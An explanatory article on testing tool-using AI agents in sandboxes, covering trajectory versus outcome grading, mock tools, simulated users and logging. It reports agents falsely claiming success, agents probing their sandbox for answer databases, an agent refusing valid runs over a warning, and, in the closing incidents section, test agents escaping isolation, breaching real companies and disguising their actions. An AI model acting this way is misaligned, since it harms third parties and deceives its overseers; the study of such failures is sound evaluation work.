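# Evaluating tool-using AI agents by trajectory and by outcome in sandboxed environments

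## What an agent evaluation consists of

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it stops. The tools are ordinary software functions, such as a web search, a database lookup or a payment. A tool call is one request by the agent to run a named function with stated arguments. Because tool calls can move money or delete files, testing an agent takes more than reading what it writes. Evaluators can examine the outcome, which is the state of the agent's environment when it stops, together with any answer the task required. They can also examine the trajectory, which is the ordered record of what happened during the attempt. They usually run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the calls take effect without affecting real systems. Much of the difficulty of agent evaluation arises because the outcome and the trajectory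 can support opposite verdicts on the same attempt.

### The agent loop

The developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* separates agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer has fixed in code which tools run and when, whereas an agent's model makes those choices as it goes. A workflow that starts by verifying a customer's identity will start that way every time, but an agent might skip the step on some runs, so evaluators have to check its steps as well as its results.

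*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and either writes a message to the user or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, possibly for hundreds of calls, until the model writes a message without requesting another call. Control then returns to the user. Developers often add a hard stop, such as a maximum number of cycles.

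The model only produces text. The scaffold, which many developers call the harness, is the software that passes the model its instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A test score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together. In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents in a simulated shop and airline, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) found that the strongest models of the day did consistently better with their built-in function calling than when they had to write each call out as formatted text. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports a much larger gain, with Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, rising from 42 to 95 percent after staff fixed bugs in the test and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. Because both changed, the figures do not show how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

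### Tasks, runs and graders

A task is one test case, with a starting state, an instruction and success criteria. In the τ-bench shop, the starting state is a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent also receives a written policy. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. To meet the success criteria, the agent must tell her the figures 54.04 and 41.64, and the return of the bottle must be the only change to the database.

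A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Language models' output varies between runs, so evaluators repeat tasks. Each run produces an outcome and a trajectory (also called a transcript or trace). The trajectory contains the messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning from the model.

A grader is code, a model or a person that scores some part of a run, and one task can have several graders. In Anthropic's example of a refund task, code checks the outcome by confirming that the support ticket is resolved and the refund processed. The remaining checks cover the trajectory. Code confirms that the agent called functions to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 dollars and send a confirmation, and that the conversation stayed within ten turns. A language model acting as grader, called a model judge, then assesses the conversation for empathy and a clear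 explanation.

A trajectory grader can be just a few lines of code. In an example from Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a user asks the agent about the weather in Mountain View, and the grader checks whether the agent ran a web search, regardless of how it worded the forecast. An agent that answered correctly from memory would fail by design, because it would have been guessing.

### The closing message and the outcome

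A run that finishes normally ends with a message to the user, which is separate from the run's result. Bolin points out that the main product of a coding agent is often the code it wrote on the user's machine, while the closing message marks the end of the loop. Anthropic makes the same point with a flight-booking agent that finishes by announcing "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

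A false success is a run in which the agent claims to have done the task but has not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. For the 1,730 runs that failed the benchmark's own check, it classified the closing messages by phrasing, separating claims of a completed action from admissions of failure. Human readers agreed with the classification in 91.5 percent of a sample of 200. In the airline and retail tasks, 45 to 48 percent of the failed runs ended in a false claim of success. The 616 false successes make up about 6 percent of all 9,876 runs.

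In the telecom tasks of the same benchmark, the share was only 3 percent of failures. In those tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the shared system and see whether anything has changed. Advani suggests that a second party who can check may reduce false claims, but warns that one domain with 15 cases cannot establish this. In another set of runs, on simulated everyday apps in a benchmark called AppWorld, the share was 75.8 percent. That figure covers only failures in which the agent had filed an explicit status, and it comes from older models such as GPT-4 Turbo, so it is a poor guide to how often current agents make false claims.

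Newer models still claim success when they have failed. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents control a robot and end by calling a function that takes a report and a yes-or-no claim of success. The agent listed there as Astra wrongly claimed success in 15.0 percent of its failed attempts, and two set-ups of Anthropic's Opus did so in 34.2 and 26.8 percent of theirs. Agents can also report failure after succeeding. Some runs hit a budget limit before the agent reports anything, so its own judgement is unknown and an evaluator should not count the missing report as an admission of failure.

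An agent can do much of a task and still falsely claim to have completed it. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed the branch to the main repository, while the request it was meant to update tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. To catch this, a grader has to check where the branch went. Other false claims are easier to catch because the trajectory already contains the contradiction. *HINTBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tells the user all five files were uploaded after the upload tool returned three successes and two failures.

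*STAGE-Claw* (2026) covers tasks involving calendars, notes, reminders and email. It does not count false claims, but 95.4 percent of its failed runs included a missing, incomplete or misdirected write to one of those tools. The agents often still produced plausible intermediate work, so a grader that read only that work would have passed many runs that left the calendar or mailbox in the wrong state.

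### From single answers to changing state

Testers mainly evaluated earlier language models by checking their responses to prompts. Once models could call functions, testers began to check the calls. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, parse each call into a syntax tree, a map of its grammatical parts, so that code can compare it with the expected call. According to the *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024), the comparison covers the function's name, its arguments and their types, and for some test items the benchmark also runs the function and checks the result. This works well for a single decision but doesn't test what follows from it. Patil and colleagues found that leading models excelled at single-turn calls but still struggled with memory, changing circumstances and long tasks. The third version of the leaderboard, according to Salesforce's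 *BFCL Audio*, moved on to tasks with several turns and several steps. Yao and colleagues argued in 2024 that existing tool-use tests gave the agent all the necessary information at the start, so they built τ-bench around a simulated customer whom the agent has to question. In τ²-bench, according to *MAVEN* (2026), the customer can act on the same state as the agent. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) groups these two benchmarks with AppWorld as tests that score the final database and the replies to the user, without matching the trajectory against a script.

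### Five runs of one refund

Anthropic names customer support as one of two especially promising uses of agents, and refunds are a typical part of that work. Suppose a shop tests a support agent on the task of refunding 40 dollars for an order. The agent has one rule to follow, which is that it must verify the customer's identity before any refund.

The agent has four functions. `verify_identity` confirms the customer's identity, `get_order` fetches the order, `check_policy` checks whether the shop's terms allow the refund, and `issue_refund` pays a stated amount. Only `issue_refund` changes the stored data. In this task, the customer is genuine, the order qualifies and no refund exists at the start. A reference trajectory is a sequence of tool calls that solves the task and that graders can use for comparison. Here it is `verify_identity`, `get_order`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund(40)`,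 with one call per turn. Real benchmarks have similar rules. For example, the retail policy in τ-bench requires the agent to authenticate every customer, even one who has already supplied a user ID, and permits at most one tool call at a time.

Five runs of the task go as follows.

| Run | Tool calls, in order | What the agent tells the customer | Stored data at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `verify_identity`, `get_order`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund(40)` | It has refunded 40 dollars | Refund of 40 dollars |
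| B | `get_order`, `issue_refund(40)` | It has refunded 40 dollars | Refund of 40 dollars |
| C | `verify_identity`, `get_order`, `check_policy` | It has refunded 40 dollars | No refund |
| D | `verify_identity`, `get_order`, `get_order`, `get_order`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund(40)` | It has refunded 40 dollars | Refund of 40 dollars |
| E | `get_order`, `verify_identity`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund(40)` | It has refunded 40 dollars | Refund of 40 dollars |

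Run A is surely good. The closing messages are all the same, so they can't be used to tell which of the other runs are good.

The stored data show that run C was a false success, because the agent prepared the refund correctly and announced it but never made it. However, run B looks as good as run A in the same data, even though the agent in run B paid out money without checking who was asking. This did no harm because the customer was genuine. An impostor would have received the 40 dollars after the same two calls. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own benchmark, where an agent can reach the right final database even if it skips the customer confirmation that the policy requires.

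In run D, the agent obeyed the rule and delivered the refund, but it fetched the same order three times. The repeated fetches may be trivial waste, or they may be a sign that the agent lost track of what it had already read, which would matter more on a longer task.

Run E is harder to judge because the agent fetched the order before it verified the customer, so its calls are in a different sequence from the reference. The shop's rule forbids only a refund before verification, so run E complies. The stricter τ-bench retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation and to give out order details only afterwards. Run E would violate that policy, even though the four calls and the 40 dollars in the customer's account would be the same.

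## How sandboxed tools are built and recorded

Before the shop can run the refund task, it needs versions of `verify_identity`, `get_order`, `check_policy` and `issue_refund` that behave like the real functions without paying anyone. Some ways of building them are quick and others can take more than a year, and each distorts the test differently.

### Why evaluators use a sandbox

Agents are tested in sandboxes partly because some of their mistakes are permanent. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that a filter can stop a chatbot's harmful sentence but can't undo an email an agent has sent or a file it has deleted. A sandbox keeps such mistakes away from real customers, but it can fail, and agents under test have reached real systems.

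A sandbox also makes the scores easier to interpret. If every run starts from the same stored data, an evaluator can compare two agents knowing that neither was given an easier order. If a tool always gives the same reply to the same call, the evaluator can repeat a failed run and look for the cause. The evaluator also controls the software, and so can log every call and reply, including those the agent never mentions to the user. The evaluator can also make `issue_refund` time out to see whether the agent tries again and pays the refund twice.

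The table lists five ways to build tools, roughly from the most controlled to the most realistic. The order is rough because a language model's imitation of a tool can be less realistic than well-written code. One test can combine several kinds of tools.

| Kind of tool | What the evaluator supplies | What the agent gets back | Main cost | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canned replies | Recorded calls and their results | The stored result of a matching call | Making the recordings | Writes change nothing, and unrecorded calls fail |
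| Mock service | Code for each function and a filled database | A reply computed from the current data | Programming and checking | Missing features, delays and limits |
| Container or virtual machine | A disk image with the software installed | The real software's output | Computing power and security work | A missing or restricted outside world |
| Imitation by a language model | A description of each tool and some starting facts | A reply that the model writes | A model query for every call | Invented or inconsistent replies |
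| Live service | Real accounts | The real reply | Clean-up and the risk of harm | Conditions that change between runs |

### Canned replies

A canned reply is a stored result that the software returns whenever the agent makes a matching call. *StableToolBench* (2024) used canned replies to make ToolBench, an older benchmark that relied on real web services, more stable. Its server stores the response to each call and reuses it for identical calls. If no response is stored, a language model writes one, using real stored calls as examples.

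Deciding whether a call matches a recording is difficult. In *Firefly* (2026), a simple rule first searches the recordings for the agent's call. If it finds no match, a language model compares the call with the most similar recorded calls. If two calls mean the same thing, for instance if they differ only in whether a search term is plural, the model returns the recorded output unchanged. If they differ in a minor detail, such as the file format, it writes a new reply based on the recordings. It rejects any other call with a tool error. Of the replies that reached the agent, 78.9 percent were exact copies of real output.

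In the last case, an agent that makes a sensible call nobody recorded gets an error that the real service would not have returned. Canned replies also can't reflect what the agent has done. If the shop used them for the refund task, `get_order` would still show the order as unrefunded after `issue_refund(40)`, and an agent that checked its work might issue a second refund. Canned replies therefore suit tools that only read data, such as a search engine.

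### Mock services with stored state

A mock service is a working imitation of an outside service, with its own stored state, so a refund that the agent makes in one call shows up in the next. The shop in τ-bench is one example. Large mock services take a lot of work to build. According to figures cited in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code, with about 1,800 tests of the code itself.

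*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) uses mock versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. Each is a separate program with its own database and accepts the same kinds of request as the real service. To check the mocks, the team captured 169 pairs of requests and replies from real accounts and wrote 328 automated tests that compare the mocks with them. They found 11 recurring kinds of bug, such as returning a whole record after an edit when the real service returns only a few fields, or including an empty field that the real service leaves out. They fixed all 11 before testing any agents.

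Of the 44 tasks, 14 involve more than one service. In one of these, which no model completed, the agent has to read an on-call schedule in Docs, check Calendar for leave, find out from Slack who has agreed to swap, and post the new rota. Before each task, the software saves a snapshot of the databases. When the agent stops, code written for that task compares the databases with the snapshot and checks, for example, whether an email went to the right person.

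Scores on the 24 safety tasks range from −1 to 1. An agent that does nothing gets 0, and one that forwards confidential figures or deletes protected emails gets a negative score. Li, Choe and colleagues tested six models in four scaffolds. Given instructions for the services and a set of working rules, the agents succeeded in 39 to 64 percent of runs on the ordinary tasks and took harmful actions in 7 to 33 percent of runs on the safety tasks.

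A database comparison is unreliable if the agent can read the expected answer or edit the database directly. The databases in ClawsBench were within reach of the agent's command line, so Li, Choe and colleagues ran the agent under a user account that had no permission to open them or the task files. They also left out the usual program for reading such databases. Some agents still tried to get around these restrictions. In the sequence the team describes, an agent listed the system's settings, found the addresses of the mock services, and tried to open the calendar database with the missing program. It then tried Python, got a permission error, and went back to using the service normally. The team saw no successful bypass in 7,224 runs. Agents that tried still scored between 0.9 and 1.0 on their tasks, which the team takes as a sign of opportunism rather than hostility.

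The mocks still differ from the real services. They cover 45 of Slack's 83 functions, and none of them limits request rates, responds slowly, or lets several people edit at once. An agent that sends a thousand requests a minute would do well here but might be locked out of the real Gmail. The mocks also display a warning that authentication is disabled, which the real services don't show. This warning affected the scores. In a scaffold called OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 refused 39 runs across 21 tasks because of it, although in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold it continued despite the same warning. The refusals made GPT-5.4 look less capable but also safer, and the team gives them as part of the reason it had the lowest rate of harmful actions on OpenClaw, 7 percent.

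Nobody has shown how accurate a mock needs to be. Li, Choe and colleagues say they can't confirm that simpler mocks would have produced different scores. Accurate error messages are probably worth the effort, since an agent uses them to decide what to try next. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared coded imitations of 14 tools from the office suite Lark with 50 recorded calls to the real tools, half of which had failed. It set each imitation to the state the real service had been in before the call. A baseline simulator returned generic errors instead of the server's specific codes, while the more careful imitation was roughly three times as similar to the real wording as the baseline was.

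### Containers and virtual machines

A coding agent needs a whole computer, with files, programs and a command line. Evaluators have no reason to write a mock of all that, because the real software is free to copy. They run it in a container, a part of a computer that the operating system isolates so that programs inside can access only their own files and processes. As Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planarian*, the scaffold starts a container from an image with the necessary software, runs the agent's commands inside it, and deletes it when the task ends. A virtual machine, which imitates an entire computer with its own operating system, gives stronger isolation than a container but uses more memory and starts more slowly.

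The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, maintains an open-source test framework called Inspect. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how Inspect separates the model from the place where its tools run. Inspect runs the agent loop outside the sandbox and sends in only the tool calls, so nothing happens inside unless Inspect starts it. If an agent deletes every file it can reach, the software that runs and logs the test should survive. However, AISI warns that a future agent might craft its output to attack Inspect's own code.

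The toolkit has one plugin for ordinary containers, one for large groups of containers, and one for virtual machines, which AISI recommends for high-risk tests. Under the toolkit's guidance, evaluators make three separate decisions: which tools the model may use and whether it can run code, how strongly to protect the host computer, and how much of the network the agent can reach. A test of spreadsheet skills might need little protection, but AISI also runs tests in which the agent's task is to escape the sandbox.

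Everything inside the container is real, so any distortion comes from what is missing. An agent that would normally search the web for an error message may have no network access. If it then fails to fix the bug, the evaluator has learned how it performs offline, but customers may use it with web access.

### Tools imitated by a language model

A language model can also simulate a tool. It reads a description of the function and the agent's call, then writes a plausible response. An evaluator can therefore add a new tool by describing it, without writing code for it.

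ToolEmu, from 2023, emulated 311 tools in 144 test cases to look for dangerous behaviour by agents. According to Li, Fung and colleagues, even the safest agent it tested made tool-related mistakes in 23.9 percent of cases, and 68.8 percent of the failures that ToolEmu flagged were valid real-world risks. That was accurate enough to find problems worth investigating, but a raw count of flagged failures would have made the agents look more dangerous than they were.

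An imitated tool can contradict itself, for example by confirming a refund and then showing the order as unpaid. PayPal's method in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* tries to prevent this with a proxy state, a running estimate of what a real database would contain. For each of 208 scenarios, the evaluators write down the user's goal, the starting facts, the expected final state and the agent's expected behaviour. When the agent calls a tool, one model writes the reply from the starting facts and the current proxy state. A second model, the state tracker, rereads the whole run and updates the proxy state, but records a change only if the tool reported success. At the end, a model judge compares the final proxy state and the conversation with what the evaluators expected.

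The tool imitations invented facts in 1.33 percent of runs. When the PayPal team replaced the state tracker with an older model, GPT-4o, the rate rose to 3.61 percent. It also rose when they removed some of the starting facts, so the reduction in programming work depends on writing scenarios carefully. Human annotators judged the tracker correct on 92 percent of 50 sampled steps.

The team reports that human experts and the judge agree more than 90 percent of the time. In the appendix's sample of 50 conversations, two experts and the judge all chose the same label 94.7 percent of the time for invented facts, but only 82.7 percent of the time for whether the agent had completed the goal, the label that decides the score. Three-way agreement is a stricter standard than agreement between one person and the judge, so the two claims can both be true. Still, changing only the judge, from GPT-5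 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, lowered the scores of five agents by between 5 and 12 points, although their ranking stayed the same. The experts were also reading simulated conversations, so their agreement can't show whether PayPal's real systems would have given the same replies.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) compared models' imitation of tools with real execution. It gave seven models the full stored data, the agent's call and the tool's code, and asked them for the tool's reply and the changes to the data. When the call should have changed nothing, the models got the data right 97 to 100 percent of the time. They did far worse when the call should have changed something. DeepSeek-V3.2 got the data exactly right in 22 percent of cases with one or two changes, 8.5 percent with three to six, and 4 percent with seven or more.

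In the cases with three to six changes, the same model wrote exactly the right reply 76.5 percent of the time. An agent would usually have seen a correct confirmation while the data behind it were wrong. A refund could easily be one of these cases, since it might change the order's status, the customer's balance and the transaction log. The test was strict, because a single wrong field counted as a failure and some fields may have depended on clock times the model could not know. Liu and colleagues also ran the tests with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Even so, the results are a good reason not to trust an imitated tool with the outcome of a task that changes several records.

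Imitated tools do less damage when the evaluator only needs a rough verdict. *Gecko* (2026) ran tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard with real and imitated tools and had a model judge decide from each record whether the agent had succeeded. The judge recognised 96.7 percent of the successes with real tools and 91.3 percent with imitated ones. It caught 87.5 percent of the failures in both cases.

### Live services

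An evaluator can connect the agent to the real service instead of imitating it. The replies are then realistic, but they may change over time. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) notes that earlier benchmarks built on real services often lost tools when the providers changed their interfaces. To address this, it uses tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. The content behind a standard connection can still change. Anthropic points out that, for agents that do research on the web, the correct answer can shift as pages change, so agents tested in March and June may need to give different answers to the same question.

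Live services are more useful for checking a sandbox than for replacing one. The recordings in ClawsBench are a good example to follow, because the team used real accounts to learn how the services behave, then kept the agents away from those accounts.

### Simulated users

The refund task also needs a customer. Hiring people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive, so evaluators usually have a second language model play the user, as in τ-bench. If that model misstates the order number or ends the conversation too early, the agent can fail even if it made no mistakes.

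The model that plays the customer affects the agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the customer model. The agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether the newer model was better at playing a customer or had seen the benchmark in training.

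They then asked people to play the customer in 18 of the tasks, which they had sorted into six difficulty levels by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. For participants in the United States, the gap between the human and simulated success rates averaged 15.1 percentage points across the levels. The agent succeeded with 30.8 percent of the human customers on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and with only 39.0 percent on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

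Some of that gap may be an artefact, because the same five runs seem to have been used both to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. A task that failed five times partly through bad luck will tend to go better on the next attempt, whoever plays the customer. Such luck is a weaker explanation for the differences between groups of people who did the same tasks. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the agent also succeeded less often with the second group, at 39.4 percent against 50.6 percent. Testing only with simulated customers would not have revealed these differences.

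*AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports more favourable results. Its reviewers read 312 replies from simulated users, asking whether a person with the same information would have answered similarly, and found only 4 that were wrong. Changing the model that simulated the user also had a smaller effect: the agent's score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. But a simulated user can give reasonable individual replies and still behave unlike a real customer over a whole conversation. In the τ-bench study, the simulated customers were more polite than the human ones and asked more questions.

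Comparisons between agents are more reliable than their success rates. *GAUGE* (2026) ran 25 agents with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user and again with GPT-5.4. The ordering of the agents was about equally reliable both times, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Among the top 11 agents, which were close together, the correlation with GPT-5.4 was only 0.51. One simulated user also exposed more failures than the other. A shop could use such a test to reject a clearly worse agent, but a score of 76 percent does not mean that 76 percent of its customers will get what they asked for.

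A simulated customer can also be too easily satisfied. In run C, the agent announced a refund that it never made, and a customer with no way to check might thank it and leave. *GAUGE* found a large gap between satisfaction and success with both simulated users, so a happy customer is poor evidence that the agent did the job. The default simulated customer in the PayPal tests, a "power user", makes the task easier in another way, by stating every requirement at the start. Errors by this user spoiled 3.55 percent of runs, compared with 5.14 percent for a confused user and 5.50 percent for an ambiguous one. Using the power user therefore makes it easier to attribute failures to the agent, but it leaves out the customers who are hardest to help.

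*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately introduced faults into simulated users, such as a changed goal, a forgotten constraint or a willingness to accept broken work, to test whether quality checks would catch them. It also tested six simulators against 351 real sessions. Checks that compared overall conversation patterns could miss a simulated user pursuing the wrong goal. Evaluators therefore need to compare at least a sample of individual simulated conversations with the real ones they are supposed to reproduce.

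### Reset and isolation between runs

Suppose the shop's database isn't reset after run A, so the 40-dollar refund is still there when run C begins. The agent in run C issues no refund but says it did. The grader finds the 40-dollar refund from run A and passes run C.

In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history from earlier runs. Git is software that stores old versions of code, so the history can contain a previous attempt at the same task. Looking through a project's history is a normal part of programming, so the agent didn't need to break into anything.

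Earlier runs can also lower a score by filling the memory or leaving broken files behind, which may make several later runs fail for the same reason. An evaluator who sees ten such failures learns about one fault in the test and very little about the agent. Anthropic recommends a clean environment for every run.

How an evaluator resets a tool depends on the kind of tool. A mock service can reload a snapshot of its database. A container is even simpler to reset, since the evaluator can delete it and start another from the same image. Neither method undoes changes to a service outside the sandbox. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the local files removes the report, but the remote records stay changed.

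The system Planarian can undo an agent's remote changes because it keeps a list of actions that would reverse each one. For a database, it saves the original rows before the agent edits them and can write them back later. In its developers' tests on system and database administration, this added 1 to 3 percent to task time. It works only for services where another call can reverse the change. An email to a customer can't be unsent, so the evaluator needs a mock mailbox.

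### What to record

Evaluators should first save the trajectory, including the tool results exactly as the agent received them. If a tool was down for a minute during the run, they can't find out why the agent gave up by calling the tool again later.

The record should also include snapshots of the database before and after the run, but they can't replace the trajectory. When the ClawsBench agents searched for the database files, they changed nothing in the mailbox or the calendar, so the attempts appear only in the list of commands.

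Evaluators should also record which models simulated the user and the tools, because the choice of user model alone can change a score considerably. Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with several user models. The record must also separate agent failures from test failures, since a crashed server would otherwise look the same as an agent that did nothing. In ClawsBench, 36 of the 7,260 planned runs were lost to infrastructure failures, and the team excluded them from its total of 7,224.

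## When agents under test reached real systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI disclosed that agents under test had attacked real systems or people outside the test. All the incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations, where the agent's task is to break into something. A common format is capture-the-flag, in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from another machine. Evaluators usually switch off some of a model's safeguards for these tests to find out the most it can do, so the sandbox is the main protection for people and systems outside the test.

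The agents reached real systems in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that should have been sealed. Agents tested for Anthropic and Meta had an internet connection that the evaluators didn't know about. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

### Agents that broke their isolation

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents worked in separate containers with no direct internet connection, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. From 8 July, agents used previously unknown flaws in that service to get onto the public internet. There they found login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on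 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, played a smaller part.

OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, although they should have been isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. These counts are estimates, because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of some 1,300 very long transcripts.

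The agents had a reason for trying to cheat the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI found that these 198 tasks, 22 percent of the set, made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board.

### Isolation that was never there

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the agents could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

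In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, whose name matched a real company's web address. It attacked the real company instead, taking credentials and accessing a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The agent used that company's credentials to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

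The 141,006 runs are those in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it did, so dividing the six runs by that total can't show how often an agent with an open connection will misuse it.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July review had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts and had missed a group of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs while gathering files for METR. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts with a simple check, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no other incident of similar or greater severity.

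Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, largely because Claude kept calling the real systems a simulation in its written reasoning. Staff later reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its incident, editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop now looks partly like luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead significantly less often when the added clues indicated that nobody had authorised the attack.

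Anthropic now attributes the models' behaviour to biased reasoning about whether the environment was real and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

Meta's case also involved Irregular. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that Irregular's misconfiguration had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed person who said the model had changed that company's internal systems.

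The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's incidents as one problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. Meta's experience with the same supplier supports that explanation for the open connection. But Anthropic's reruns suggest that the models would have differed in what they did with it, and a supplier's mistake can't explain that difference.

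### Internet access that evaluators had allowed

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations during testing. AISI was testing seven models on two simulated networks, and the actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. The agents didn't escape from the test environment to take them, because AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

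Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in a single run. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they are not 19 independent failures. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

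AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because it assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't need the instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

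### How the organisations found out

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all described how they discovered their incidents, and none mentions a score. In a capture-the-flag test, an outcome grader may check only whether the agent submitted the right flag. It would then give a zero both to an agent that broke into a third party's database without finding the flag and to one that gave up after five minutes.

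Security staff at AISI noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the evaluation within about an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring, three days after the unsanctioned activity had begun, because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself. The team identified the 19 actions only after stopping the evaluation, by reviewing the trajectories of all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers.

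Anthropic relied on searching stored trajectories to find the incidents, which it could not have done if it had kept only the scores. By the time of its July report, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. The incident from January went undiscovered until August.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, but those on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity brought down the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

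Hugging Face detected the break-in first. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, while investigating a separate alert about its own systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Its logs contained much of the evidence, but this helped only once someone understood it and stopped the runs.

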